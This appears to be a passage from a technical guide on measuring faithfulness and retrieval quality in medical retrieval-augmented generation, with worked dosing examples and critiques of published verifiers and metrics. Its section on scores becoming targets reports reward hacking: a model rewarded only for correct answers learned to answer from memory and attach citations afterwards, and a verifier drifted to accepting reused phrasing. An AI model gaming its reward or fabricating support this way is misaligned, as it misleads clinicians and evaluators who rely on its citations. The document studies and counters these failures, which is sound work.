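A general language model can act as a verifier without special training if the developer gives it a prompt containing the claim, the passages and the rules for each verdict. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, prompted this way, with a decision model called Jev on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The two models had almost the same balanced accuracy, 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 73.3% for Jev. But of the 198 unsupported claims, GPT-6 Astra wrongly accepted 28 and Jev 46.

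Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General language model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% |

Balanced accuracy hides this difference because it averages the two kinds of error. The middle column should count for more in a clinical audit, because an error that the verifier passes may reach a patient, while a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time.

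Price is a weak reason to choose the more lenient models. GPT-6 Astra costs $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about 5 cents, a 187-fold difference, according to do Rosario and Atef. But auditing 1,000 answers with eight claims each would cost only about $71 with GPT-6 Astra. The difference matters for a high-volume system that checks every answer as it is written. Both papers come from companies that sell related products, although both companies released their predictions so that others can check the scores.

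### Reading the generating model's attention

The methods so far compare finished text with a source. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, instead use numbers that the generating model computes while it writes. Each time a language model produces a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token influences the result. Their method, ClinTrace, turns these weights into a score for each sentence of the output:

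1. Average the attention weights over all the layers and attention units of the network.
2. For each output token, add up the weights within each source sentence and keep the largest total.
3. Combine these totals over the output sentence, for example by taking their mean.

The score measures how concentrated the model's attention was on one part of the source. A low score may be a sign that the model invented content.

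The researchers tested ClinTrace on summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen faithful sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. ClinTrace's AUROC was 0.77 for HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model, but only 0.59 for the general model Qwen3. Measuring the similarity between output and source sentences gave 0.76 and 0.70 for the same two models. The ClinTrace figures are probably a little high, because for each model the researchers picked the method of combining totals that worked best on the test data.

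Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT-Vision's sentences raised the share that were faithful from 61.7% to 72.6%. Of the 3,000 sentences, 1,150 were unfaithful, and the percentages imply that withholding removed about 490 of these and left about 660. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, labeled the sentences, and 100 of the labels were checked manually.

ClinTrace adds almost no computation, but it requires access to the model's internal weights, which companies do not offer for their hosted models. It also can't distinguish a correct reading from a misreading. A model that writes "25 mL/min" while attending closely to the protocol's "30 mL/min" would get a high score for the most dangerous claim in the belcotran answer. Attention could help a reviewer find the relevant line, but it shouldn't determine whether that line supports the claim.

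### MedRAGChecker: adding a knowledge graph

MedRAGChecker combines an NLI checker with a score from a knowledge graph to catch claims that are clinically wrong even though a passage supports them.

Ji and colleagues built the NLI checker by distillation, which means training small models to imitate a large one. GPT-4.1 labelled claims from answers to four sets of medical questions, and they trained three medical models of seven or eight billion parameters on its verdicts. Together, the small models cost $0.0004 per claim, compared with $0.02 for GPT-4.1. The three models vote on each claim, and each model's vote for a verdict is weighted in proportion to its F1 score for that verdict on held-out claims. If those F1 scores resemble the published test results, Med-Qwen2-7B has 46% of the vote on "contradict" and 29% on "entail".

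For the graph score, the system looks up the claim's subject and object in one of two graphs. DRKG, built to find new uses for existing drugs, covers 62.7% of the subject-object pairs in the claims. BioPortal, a collection of medical vocabularies, covers 94.2%. These are the paper's main figures, but its breakdown by dataset averages 65.8% and 95.3%. If the lookup fails, the system uses the text score alone.

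With DRKG, the score depends mainly on how close the subject and object are after the graph's vectors for them and the relation are combined. With BioPortal, a pair gets the highest score that applies: 0.9 if one entry lists the other as a property, such as an indication or a contraindication, 0.8 if a link between vocabularies connects them, and 0.2 to 0.7 if they share broader categories. As the paper describes it, this measures whether two things are related, but not whether the claim states the relation correctly. A drug and its listed contraindication would score 0.9 even if the claim recommended the drug.

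The system then combines the text's entailment probability p with the graph score s:

logit(P) = β × logit(p) + (1 − β) × logit(s), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

The logit is positive for values above 0.5 and negative for values below it, so a low graph score pulls the result down. The weight β sets how much the text counts, and the paper recommends 0.7. A gate applies the formula only when the graph score is below 0.3 and the entailment probability is above 0.7. Otherwise, P equals p. The gate fired on 12.3% of the claims the system could find in the graph.

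The paper's example is the claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. The text checker gives it p = 0.93, and the graph gives it s = 0.05.

1. The gate fires, since 0.05 is below 0.3 and 0.93 is above 0.7.
2. logit(0.93) = 2.59 and logit(0.05) = −2.94.
3. 0.7 × 2.59 + 0.3 × (−2.94) = 0.93.
4. Turning this logit back into a probability gives P = 0.72.

The recommended cut-off for support is 0.5, so the dangerous claim still passes. The paper reports a score of 0.18 and a verdict of "not entailed", but a score that low would require a β of about 0.26. With β at 0.7, a claim with a text score of 0.93 would fail only if its graph score were below about 0.002. The paper also recommends rescaling the graph scores to span 0 to 1, which could push a few claims that low. Anyone who adopts the default settings should run this example first.

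### How well MedRAGChecker's results hold up

The ensemble agreed with GPT-4.1 on 87.4% of test claims. Its F1 (out of 100) was 95.0 for "neutral", but 52.8 for "entail" and 41.3 for "contradict". The gap arises because neutral claims were so common, making up roughly 85% of the test set, judging from these four figures. A program that always answered "neutral" would therefore have been about 85% accurate without finding any contradictions. An F1 of 41.3 could mean, for instance, that the ensemble missed nearly six in ten contradictions and that nearly six in ten of the contradictions it reported were false.

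Several of the paper's averages do not match its tables. The ensemble's F1 scores for the three verdicts average 63.0, but the paper gives 60.5. For using one model alone, the paper recommends Med42-Llama3-8B because it has the best average, printed as 67.3, but that model's three scores average 57.4. Med-Qwen2-7B averages 59.1 and is much better at finding contradictions, with an F1 of 42.4 against 27.3.

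The main finding has a similar problem. Ji and colleagues report that DRKG raised the share of contradicted claims from 29.2% to 34.2% and that BioPortal lowered it to 25.2%, and they attribute the difference to coverage. The 29.2% and 34.2% can be reproduced only by including a fourth model, PMC-LLaMA-13B, which the paper says it excluded for poor output. For the three remaining models the averages are:

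| Setting | Claims judged contradicted |
|---|---|
| Text only | 19.9% |
| Text and DRKG, no gate | 21.1% |
| Text and BioPortal, no gate | 20.4% |
| Text and BioPortal, with gate | 15.0% |

Without the gate, the two graphs differ by less than a point. Most of the improvement comes from the gate, so these results are weak evidence that coverage matters.

Even the gate's effect is hard to interpret. The gate can only lower a claim's support under the formula, yet the share of supported claims rose for all three models. One possible cause is the last step, which replaces the checker's raw entailment value with the logit of P. If the two values are on different scales, this could turn neutral claims into supported ones even where the gate was not triggered.

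Human checks do not settle whether adding the graph improves the verdicts. Two annotators judged 86 claims for which the graph had changed the verdict between "entail" and "not entail". They reportedly agreed with the text-only verdict on 63.4% of the claims and with the combined verdict on 69.8%. These figures can't both be right for the same claims, because an annotator can agree with only one of two opposite verdicts, so the percentages can't add up to more than 100. The annotators also had to judge from the passages alone. A claim that is medically wrong but supported by the passage therefore counts as supported, and the test penalises the corrections the graph is meant to make.

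The results by topic are more informative for protocols. The graph corrected 72% of the changed verdicts on drugs and their side effects, but worsened 23% of those on lifestyle and general guideline advice. For a faithfulness audit, keeping the graph separate from the retrieved text is better, as González and colleagues do by labelling a claim "supported by context only" or "supported by KG only". A clinician can then review claims that conflict with the graph, while the faithfulness score still measures support from the retrieved text.

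Ji and colleagues also compared MedRAGChecker with two general tools, RAGAS (the Ragas library mentioned earlier) and RAGChecker. All three scored the same answers, written by Med42-Llama3-8B:

| Questions | MedRAGChecker | RAGAS | RAGChecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 88.9 | 89.5 | 87.2 |
| MedQuAD | 87.6 | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| MedRedQA | 82.4 | 82.1 | 81.5 |
| LiveQA | 82.5 | 74.9 | 70.8 |

The paper calls these scores comparable, but they differ by almost 12 points on LiveQA, a set of real consumer questions. No humans scored these answers, so nobody can tell which tool was most accurate. In another table, GPT-4.1 rated the same model's answers 70.3% supported on LiveQA and 32.0% on MedRedQA, where all three tools had reported more than 80%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on 96% of the PubMedQA claims but on only 32% of those from MedRedQA, which is drawn from a Reddit forum.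 A hospital that wants to require a minimum score, such as 80%, would first have to specify the tool, the model it uses and the type of question.

### Why clinical claims defeat verifiers

Masimov and colleagues warn about errors such as a wrong threshold or drug class. These errors may change only a digit or a word, so a verifier that relies on shared wording can miss them. When Rao and colleagues rewarded their model only for correct verdicts in the right format, instead of training it on written reasoning, it drifted towards accepting any claim that reused the document's phrases.

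Detecting **shifted thresholds** requires arithmetic. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into 2,634 claims, half of them with a wrong result. Their checker judged 52.2% correctly and MiniCheck 51.3%, both close to chance. Larger models do sums like these easily, so these results are mainly a reason not to use small checkers for doses.

Matching numbers is no substitute for judging whether a passage supports a claim. Hobbs and Hinson's system has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. In their test, it wrongly rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. Such a rule could reject claim 1 of the belcotran answer, because the protocol gives only ranges. It could also accept "the full dose is for a clearance of 15 mL/min or more", which is dangerously wrong but uses only numbers from the protocol. A useful rule would have to extract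 each range with its dose and test whether the patient's value falls within that range.

**Unit changes** can lead a verifier to reject supported claims or accept unsupported ones. A clearance of 30 mL/min is the same as 0.5 mL/s, so a correct conversion can look like a contradiction. A dose of "100 micrograms" is a thousandth of "100 mg", but the wording is similar enough that the two can look like a match. A short program can convert both texts to the same units before the verifier compares them.

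**Strengthened recommendations** fit poorly into three verdicts. If a drug "may be considered" in the guideline and "is recommended" in the claim, the passage does not state the opposite, but "not found" suggests that the guideline doesn't mention the drug. Zhang and colleagues have their judge decide whether a claim overstates a point in the source or adds one that isn't there. If that distinction were recorded next to the verdict, a reviewer would know whether to correct the wording or look for another source.

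Verifiers can also miss a change from **association to cause**. Deka and Singh list this among the typical faults of fluent health explanations, along with dropping uncertainty and extending a result to other groups of patients. Suppose a guideline states that patients who took belcotran with food reported fewer stomach complaints. The claim "taking belcotran with food prevents stomach complaints" has the same subject and nearly the same words, but the guideline doesn't support it, because the patients who took the drug with food may have differed from the others in other ways. A knowledge graph that records only that two things are linked can't catch this error either.

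Finally, **support may be spread over several passages**. If the heading "for adults with reduced kidney function" is in one chunk and the dose for a clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min is in another, neither chunk fully supports claim 1. A verifier that looks for one supporting passage, as the MedRAGChecker prompt does, may then return "not found" for a correct claim. Rao and colleagues found that failing to combine evidence was a major source of errors for their checker on LLM-AggreFact. Attaching the heading to every chunk solves the simplest cases. For the rest, the verifier needs all the passages in one input and an instruction to look for support for the patient group, the condition and the dose separately.

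## Turning verdicts into a faithfulness score

Written as a formula, the faithfulness of an answer is

F = |V| / |S|,

where S is the set of claims in the answer and V is the set of claims that the verifier judged supported. For the belcotran answer, this gives 6/8 = 0.75.

Es, James and colleagues (2023) published this formula in *Ragas*, the paper behind the library of the same name. They used one prompt to have GPT-3.5 extract one or more statements from each sentence of the answer, and a second to have it judge whether the context supports each statement, giving a brief explanation and then a yes or no.

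The Ragas paper tested the score on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, which ChatGPT could not know from its training. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Two annotators then picked the more faithful answer in each pair. The answer with the higher Ragas score matched their choice 95% of the time. When ChatGPT rated the answers from 0 to 10 instead, its ratings matched their choice 72% of the time, and when it was asked to pick the better answer, it matched 54% of the time.

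That was an easy test, because an answer invented without the page usually differs from it in obvious ways. It also only ranked pairs of answers, so it can't show whether a score of 0.75 is accurate. Newer studies with better models come closer to testing that. *ragR* (2026), which reimplements the Ragas metrics in the programming language R, matched human annotators on 90.1% to 93.1% of faithfulness verdicts. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers to general-knowledge questions. Their scores correlated at 0.96 with each other and above 0.77 with those from Ragas running on GPT-5.1.

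### What counts against an answer

Other tools report a "faithfulness" score but treat claims not found in the context differently. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* documentation counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the context. *Faithfulness Metric*, from the version of DeepEval for the programming language Elixir (DeepEvalEx), gives the formula as supported claims plus unverifiable claims, divided by all claims. This raises the belcotran answer's score to 7/8, because the advice about food no longer counts against it.

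The lenient rule can give unsupported answers very high scores when the search fails. If the retrieved context is only a table of contents, it contradicts almost nothing, so an answer with 20 invented claims could score 1.0. DeepEval has an option to penalise such claims, but it is off by default. According to an FAQ in DeepEval's documentation, a true claim absent from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, which doesn't match the default rule.

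Axion's *Faithfulness* page describes a library that gives each verdict a weight: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for no evidence and −1 for a contradiction. The score is the average weight, with negative averages raised to 0. A strict mode, which Axion recommends for medicine, lowers the weight for no evidence to −1.

| Rule | Calculation for the belcotran answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
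| Ragas | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| DeepEval, default | (6 + 1)/8 | 0.875 |
| DeepEval, penalising claims not found | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| DeepEval, strict mode | Any fault gives 0 | 0 |
| Axion, default | (6 + 0 − 1)/8 | 0.625 |
| Axion, strict mode | (6 − 1 − 1)/8 | 0.50 |

DeepEval and Axion set the default pass mark at 0.5. Under DeepEval's default rule, an answer can therefore pass even if the protocol contradicts half of its claims.

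DeepEval also has a mode that skips the list of claims. The decision model Jev instead answers three questions about the whole answer: whether the context supports every claim, whether the answer is free of contradictions with the context, and how much of the answer is grounded in it. The first question has twice the weight of each of the others. If Jev correctly scored the belcotran answer 0 on the first two questions and put the grounded share at 0.75, the faithfulness score would be (2 × 0 + 0 + 0.75)/4, or about 0.19. The same answer, checked against the same protocol, would now fail.

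### Separating wrong claims from right ones without a source

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same faithfulness formula as Ragas but also compares every claim with a reference answer. If the reference confirms an unsupported claim, the claim counts as "self-knowledge", because the model must have supplied it from its training. Otherwise, the unsupported claim counts as a "hallucination".

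If a pharmacist's reference answer for belcotran includes the manufacturer's leaflet advice to take the drug with food, claim 8 is self-knowledge and the wrong threshold in claim 4 is a hallucination, so each rate is 12.5%. If the reference doesn't mention food, claim 8 is also a hallucination and the hallucination rate is 25%. The two rates always add up to the share of claims that are unsupported.

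Separating the two kinds of unsupported claim is useful because they need different repairs. Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten fields, including biomedicine. For GPT-4 with keyword search, 12.1% of claims were unsupported: 8.7% were hallucinations and 3.4% were self-knowledge, which is correct but unsupported. More than a quarter of the unsupported claims were therefore correct, and a hospital would need to add a source for those rather than correct the answer.

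RAGChecker also measures "noise sensitivity", the share of claims that a retrieved passage supports but the reference does not. In principle, this catches faithful errors, such as a threshold copied from a superseded guideline. Noise sensitivity ranged from 30% to 42% across the eight systems, far above the hallucination rates of 3% to 10%. Many of those claims were probably harmless, because RAGChecker counts anything missing from the reference as incorrect. If the pharmacist's reference gave only the half dose, four correct belcotran claims (3, 5, 6 and 7) would count as noise. The measure works only if the reference covers everything a good answer might include.

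### Weighting claims by clinical severity

These rules all treat a wrong dose the same as wrong advice about food. Axion lets users change its weights, but the weights depend on the verdict, not on the claim's subject. One remedy is to weight each claim by the harm it could do if wrong, then divide the weight of the supported claims by the total weight of all claims.

If the claims about who should take which dose (1 to 5) each have a weight of 5, the claims about monitoring (6 and 7) a weight of 2, and the claim about food a weight of 1, the total weight is 30. The supported claims make up 24 of that, so the score is 24/30 = 0.80. The weighting was meant to penalise the dangerous threshold, but it raised the score because the four correct dosing claims gained as much weight each as the wrong one. Raising the dosing weight from 5 to 50 leaves the score at 0.80.

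Severity is more useful when reported separately from the average score. A report could give the faithfulness as 0.75 and add that the answer has one severe and one minor unsupported claim. Any answer with a severe unsupported claim could then go to a clinician, whatever its score. Raters should assign severity before seeing the verdicts, so that they don't label a claim "minor" because it failed.

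### Refusals and answers without claims

If an answer contains no checkable claims, the formula divides zero by zero, so the score is undefined. In *Getting nan(not a number) when evaluating faithfulness*, aldrinjenson (2024) reported this kind of result to the Ragas developers after asking a system questions that its documents did not cover.

How the auditor handles refusals can matter more than which model is used. Suppose a system refuses to answer 20 of 100 questions and averages 0.90 on the rest. Its score is 0.90 if the auditor leaves out the refusals, 0.92 if each counts as 1, and 0.72 if each counts as 0.

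Some refusals do produce a claim. Lewis and colleagues instructed their NICE system to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found" when the passages did not help. A decomposer might extract that sentence as a claim, which Ragas would probably mark as unsupported and DeepEval would probably accept. Neither verdict is useful, because whether a refusal is correct depends on whether the protocol has an answer. An audit should leave refusals out of the average and report the number of correct and incorrect refusals separately.

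### From one answer to a whole system

There are two ways to combine the scores of many answers. The *FaithfulnessEvaluator* in Haystack, a toolkit for building RAG systems, scores each answer and averages the scores. The alternative is to pool the claims from all the answers and compute the share that is supported. For the belcotran answer, with 6 of 8 claims supported, and a short answer with 2 of 2, averaging gives (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875 and pooling gives 8/10 = 0.80.

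Averaging over answers gives each question equal weight, while pooling claims gives long answers more weight. If long answers contain most of the errors, as in this example, the average over answers is higher than the pooled score. An auditor can easily report both.

Neither figure gives the share of answers with no unsupported claims, which is what a clinician who reads one answer at a time would want to know. If each claim has a 95% chance of support and an answer has ten independent claims, the chance that all ten are supported is

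0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

About four answers in ten would therefore contain at least one unsupported claim. These numbers are realistic. In Ru and colleagues' tests, Mixtral with vector search averaged ten claims per answer at 95.2% faithfulness, which would leave 61% of answers with no unsupported claims. GPT-4 with keyword search averaged twelve claims at 87.9%, which would leave 21%. For 95% of ten-claim answers to have no unsupported claims, a system would need about 99.5% of its claims to be supported.

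Claims in the same answer are rarely independent, though. When a search returns the wrong passages, many claims lose their support at once, so unsupported claims cluster in a few answers and more of the others are clean. Suppose that 90% of searches succeed and give each claim a 99% chance of support, while the other 10% fail and give each claim a 59% chance. The overall share of supported claims is still 95%, but now 81% of answers are clean.

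When 95% of claims are supported, anywhere from 50% to 95% of answers can be clean, depending on how the unsupported claims are distributed. If they are clustered as tightly as possible, 5% of answers have no supported claims and the other 95% are clean. If they are spread so that no answer has more than one, 50% are clean. The auditor already has the verdicts, so they can count the clean answers without estimating the dependence between claims.

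### The NICE study

Lewis and colleagues measured the faithfulness of answers based on 300 NICE guidelines, then had clinicians review the same answers. Their system searched 10,195 chunks of the guidelines, gave the model the ten best matches, and told it to use nothing else. They compiled 70 questions and reference answers by hand, and each question could be answered from a single guideline. GPT-4.1-Mini judged the claims, using Ragas with prompts adapted for medicine.

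| Model | Faithfulness without retrieval | Faithfulness with ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.348 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.596 | 0.993 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.589 | 0.991 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 0.566 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 0.550 | 0.983 |

Meditron3-8B, a medical model without retrieval, scored 0.430. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.883 when it could search NICE's website instead of the researchers' index.

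The researchers describe the low scores in the middle column as a sign of hallucination, which I think goes too far. Those models answered from memory, so a correct statement missing from the NICE text would lower their scores. The scores do show that retrieval kept the answers much closer to the guidelines.

With retrieval, the scores are so high that they barely separate the models. The researchers traced o4-mini's half-percent shortfall from a perfect score to three anomalies, so about 67 of its 70 answers had no rejected claims. The worst score, 0.857, equals six supported claims out of seven. The rejected claim, about a follow-up test for adults with suspected thyroid disease, was correct. The guideline gives the instruction on a separate line below two bullet points, one about adults and one about children and young people, but the judge applied it only to children and young people.

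The gap between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 is 0.002, which adds up to 0.14 over 70 answers. That is about one claim in a single seven-claim answer, no larger than this one mistake by the judge. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) found similarly high scores when people did the rating. Three annotators gave 100 answers from a working RAG system an average faithfulness of 4.78 out of 5, with almost no variation between answers.

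### Why the more faithful model was less safe

Seven clinicians from the UK's National Health Service, with specialties including general practice, emergency medicine and psychiatry, reviewed o4-mini's and GPT-4.1's answers to the same 70 questions. They gave each answer 1 point if it was complete, 0.5 if partial and 0 if wrong, and separately marked it as safe or unsafe.

| Average per clinician, out of 70 answers | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
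|---|---|---|
| Accuracy points | 67.6 (96.6%) | 69.1 (98.7%) |
| Complete answers | 65.6 | 68.3 |
| Partial answers | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Wrong answers | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Unsafe answers | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The model with the higher faithfulness score had three times as many unsafe answers. Lewis and colleagues report that these were mainly incomplete answers rather than hallucinations, and left out details such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. Faithfulness doesn't measure omissions, because a statement the model never wrote produces no claim to give a verdict on. If a guideline lists three reasons to refer a patient and the answer gives two of them correctly, its faithfulness is 1.0, but a patient who meets only the third may not be referred.

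The missing details were probably in the passages, since retrieval scored perfectly on these questions. RAGChecker measures this kind of fault with context utilisation, the share of the reference claims found in the retrieved passages that also appear in the answer. In Ru and colleagues' tests, context utilisation was only 55% to 61% for systems whose faithfulness was 88% to 96%. Ragas had no equivalent measure, and Lewis and colleagues give this as the reason its results differed from the clinicians' on safety.

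The ranking of the two models is less certain than the explanation. A difference of two unsafe answers in 70 is small, and having seven clinicians rate the same answers doesn't increase the number of questions tested. The paper nevertheless recommends models like GPT-4.1 over "reasoning" models like o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It cites the option to set GPT-4.1's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from the output. But that setting makes an answer repeatable without ensuring that it is complete, and comparing one model of each type can't separate the effect of reasoning from the models' other differences.

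### When the score becomes a target

A developer who tunes a system to raise its faithfulness can succeed without making the answers any better. The belcotran answer offers several ways to do it:

- **Say less.** An answer that contains only claim 1 scores 1/1, but omits the amount and the monitoring.
- **Copy.** Pasting in the whole protocol also scores 1.0, and leaves the clinician to find the right line.
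- **Pad.** Adding eight more supported statements raises the score from 6/8 to 14/16, or 0.875, while the dangerous threshold stays in the answer.

Retrieving more text can also raise the score, because each claim has more text to match. When Ru and colleagues increased the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 20, faithfulness rose from 88.1% to 92.2%, but noise sensitivity also rose, from 34.0% to 35.4%.

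One response is to train and test a system on more than one measure. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, built a seven-billion-parameter model that searches guidelines, a knowledge graph and PubMed, writes a summary of the evidence with citations, and then answers. They trained it with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. They report two measures of the evidence summary:

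- **Fabrication rate** is the share of claims that have no citation or whose cited passages do not support them. It is stricter than the unsupported share, because support from a passage that the claim does not cite doesn't count.
- **Evidence completeness F1** compares the summary with a list of claims that physicians think it should contain. Precision P is the share of the summary's claims that match the list, recall R is the share of the list that the summary covers, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

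Recall penalises short answers. Suppose the physicians' list for belcotran has four claims, covering the half dose, its amount, and the two monitoring claims. An answer that includes only the half-dose claim has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4, so its F1 is 0.40. The original answer makes eight claims, including all four on the list, so its F1 is 0.67. Copying the protocol produces about seven claims, four of which are on the list, for an F1 of 0.73. An answer with just the four listed claims has an F1 of 1.0.

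The researchers compared three versions of the model, each trained differently, with GPT-4o using the same search tools as a reference:

| Model | Accuracy on medical exam and research questions | Fabrication rate | Evidence completeness F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| Rewarded only for right answers | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| Full MedAgent-R1 | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |
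| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 8.8% | 79.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate but nearly doubled its fabrication rate, because it had learned to answer from memory and attach citations afterwards. An overall quality score that combined five ratings still rose from 3.42 to 3.65 out of 5, so it did not reveal that the rating for factual support had fallen from 3.25 to 2.82.

The full version gives credit for a right answer only if every claim in the summary passes a check against its own citations. An NLI model must give each claim a probability of support above 0.7, and a single failure brings a penalty. An average would be easier to exploit, because nine claims at 0.99 and one at 0.05 average 0.90 even though the last is almost certainly unsupported. An empty summary gets the same penalty, so the language model can't avoid it by writing nothing. When Chen and colleagues removed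 the condition on accuracy credit but still rewarded faithfulness, the fabrication rate rose to 12.8%.

The researchers also looked for signs of gaming. The full model's sentences were no vaguer than those of the version rewarded only for right answers, with 2.3 specific medical terms per sentence against 2.1. Its wording overlapped somewhat more with the sources (0.34 against 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1), but 78% of the 50 outputs they read combined several passages. When they replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant ones, the full model's accuracy fell by 16.6 points and the other version's by 5.2, so the full model relied much more on what it retrieved.

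The fall in fabrication is partly to be expected, because the reward and the fabrication rate test nearly the same thing, though with different judges. The rise in evidence completeness F1 is more convincing, because the reward did not use the physicians' lists. Making those lists took a lot of work, since three physicians had to write and cross-check reference claims for 800 questions. A hospital that wanted to detect omissions in the same way would need such lists for its own protocols.

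## Measuring whether the right passages were retrieved

A faithfulness score doesn't measure whether the right passages were retrieved, so an auditor has to measure retrieval separately. The usual measures are context relevance, context precision and context recall, and the same passages can score very differently on each.

### Three measures on one list of passages

So far the belcotran system has had the whole protocol as its context. Suppose that the hospital instead cuts the protocol into passages and stores them with its other documents. A clinician again asks what dose to give an adult with a creatinine clearance of 20 mL/min, and the search returns five passages:

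| Rank | Passage | Useful? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult protocol: "Creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min or more: give the full dose, 100 mg twice daily." | No |
| 2 | Adult protocol: "Creatinine clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min: give a half dose, 50 mg twice daily. Creatinine clearance below 15 mL/min: do not give belcotran." | Yes |
| 3 | Children's protocol: "Give 1 mg/kg of belcotran twice daily. Round the dose down to the nearest 10 mg." | No |
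| 4 | Pre-treatment checklist: "Measure creatinine clearance before the first dose of belcotran. Record the patient's weight." | Yes |
| 5 | Pharmacy notice: "Store belcotran tablets below 25 °C." | No |

The last column is based on a pharmacist's reference answer, which makes four claims: this patient needs a half dose, the half dose is 50 mg twice daily, staff should measure creatinine clearance before the first dose, and they should measure it again every 3 months.

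**Context relevance** is how much of the retrieved context bears on the question. Es and colleagues had a language model extract the sentences that could help to answer the question, then computed

context relevance = extracted sentences / all sentences in the context.

The five passages contain eight sentences. If the model extracts the first sentence of passage 2 and the first of passage 4, the score is 2/8 = 0.25. This score was the hardest of the paper's measures to get right. When annotators compared a focused context with a padded one, the score matched their choice 70% of the time, compared with 95% for the faithfulness score. ChatGPT often failed to pick out the crucial sentences, especially in long contexts.

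The Ragas library has since changed the method. According to *Nvidia Metrics*, a page in its documentation, a language model rates the whole context 0, 1 or 2 with each of two prompts. The library halves each rating and averages the results. Ratings of 1 and 2 would give the belcotran passages (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75, three times the old score. In the documentation's example, two passages get full marks because together they answer the question. The new score therefore depends more on whether the context is enough than on how much of it is useful, so it isn't comparable with scores from the 2023 formula.

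**Context precision** rewards a search for ranking useful passages first. The Ragas page *Context Precision* gives the formula

context precision = Σ (Precision@k × vₖ) / number of useful passages in the list,

where Precision@k is the share of the first k passages that are useful, and vₖ is 1 if passage k is useful and 0 if it isn't. Here the useful passages are at ranks 2 and 4. One of the first two passages is useful, and two of the first four, so the score is (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.50. Moving the useful passages to the top two ranks would raise the score to 1.0, although three of the five passages would still be useless. A search that returned only passage 2 would also score 1.0, despite finding nothing about monitoring.

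If there is no reference answer, Ragas can compare each passage with the generated answer instead, a measure known as "context utilization". (RAGChecker has a different measure with the same name.) The belcotran answer mentions the full dose as well as the half dose, so passage 1 now counts as useful and the score rises to (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92, even though the search has not improved. If the answer wrongly used the children's dose, passage 3 would count as useful too.

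**Context recall** is the share of the information needed for a right answer that the search found. *Context Recall*, also from the Ragas documentation, computes it as

context recall = reference claims that the context supports / all reference claims.

The passages support three of the pharmacist's four claims, so recall is 0.75. They don't support the claim that the measurement should be repeated every 3 months. Recall always needs a reference and is only as reliable as that reference. If the pharmacist had forgotten monitoring, recall would be 2/2. Whoever writes the reference should work from the full protocol, not the search results.

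| Measure | Calculation | Score | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context relevance, 2023 formula | 2/8 | 0.25 | No |
| Context relevance, current version | (0.5 + 1)/2 | 0.75 | No |
| Context precision | (1/2 + 2/4)/2 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Context utilization | (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 | 0.92 | No, but needs the generated answer |
| Context recall | 3/4 | 0.75 | Yes |

For protocols, recall matters most. A useless passage costs some attention, but a missing one can leave the model without the patient's dose.

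### Passages on topic that lack the answer

If the search had missed passage 2, the other four passages would all still be about belcotran, and two would give doses, but none would give the dose for this patient. These four passages would not be sufficient context as Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define it in *Sufficient Context*. A question has sufficient context if it has a plausible answer given the information in the passages. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

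The definition needs no reference answer, so a program can apply it to live questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 general-knowledge cases. Checking whether the reference answer appeared in the text was right 81% of the time. The sample is small and not medical, so a hospital would have to label some of its own questions before relying on such a rater.

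Sufficient context can still be wrong. The superseded guideline with a 48-hour limit for early cardioversion counts as sufficient context for a question about that limit, because it contains a plausible answer.

Joren and colleagues also found that models declined fewer questions when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. When the context was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining, but they were right 35% to 62% of the time. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the question allowed only yes or no, so a guess could be right. Declining every question with insufficient context would therefore discard many correct answers. The researchers instead used the sufficiency label together with the model's own confidence to decide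 when to answer, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%. This method is less useful for a system restricted to a protocol, because an answer that happens to be correct still needs a source in the protocol.

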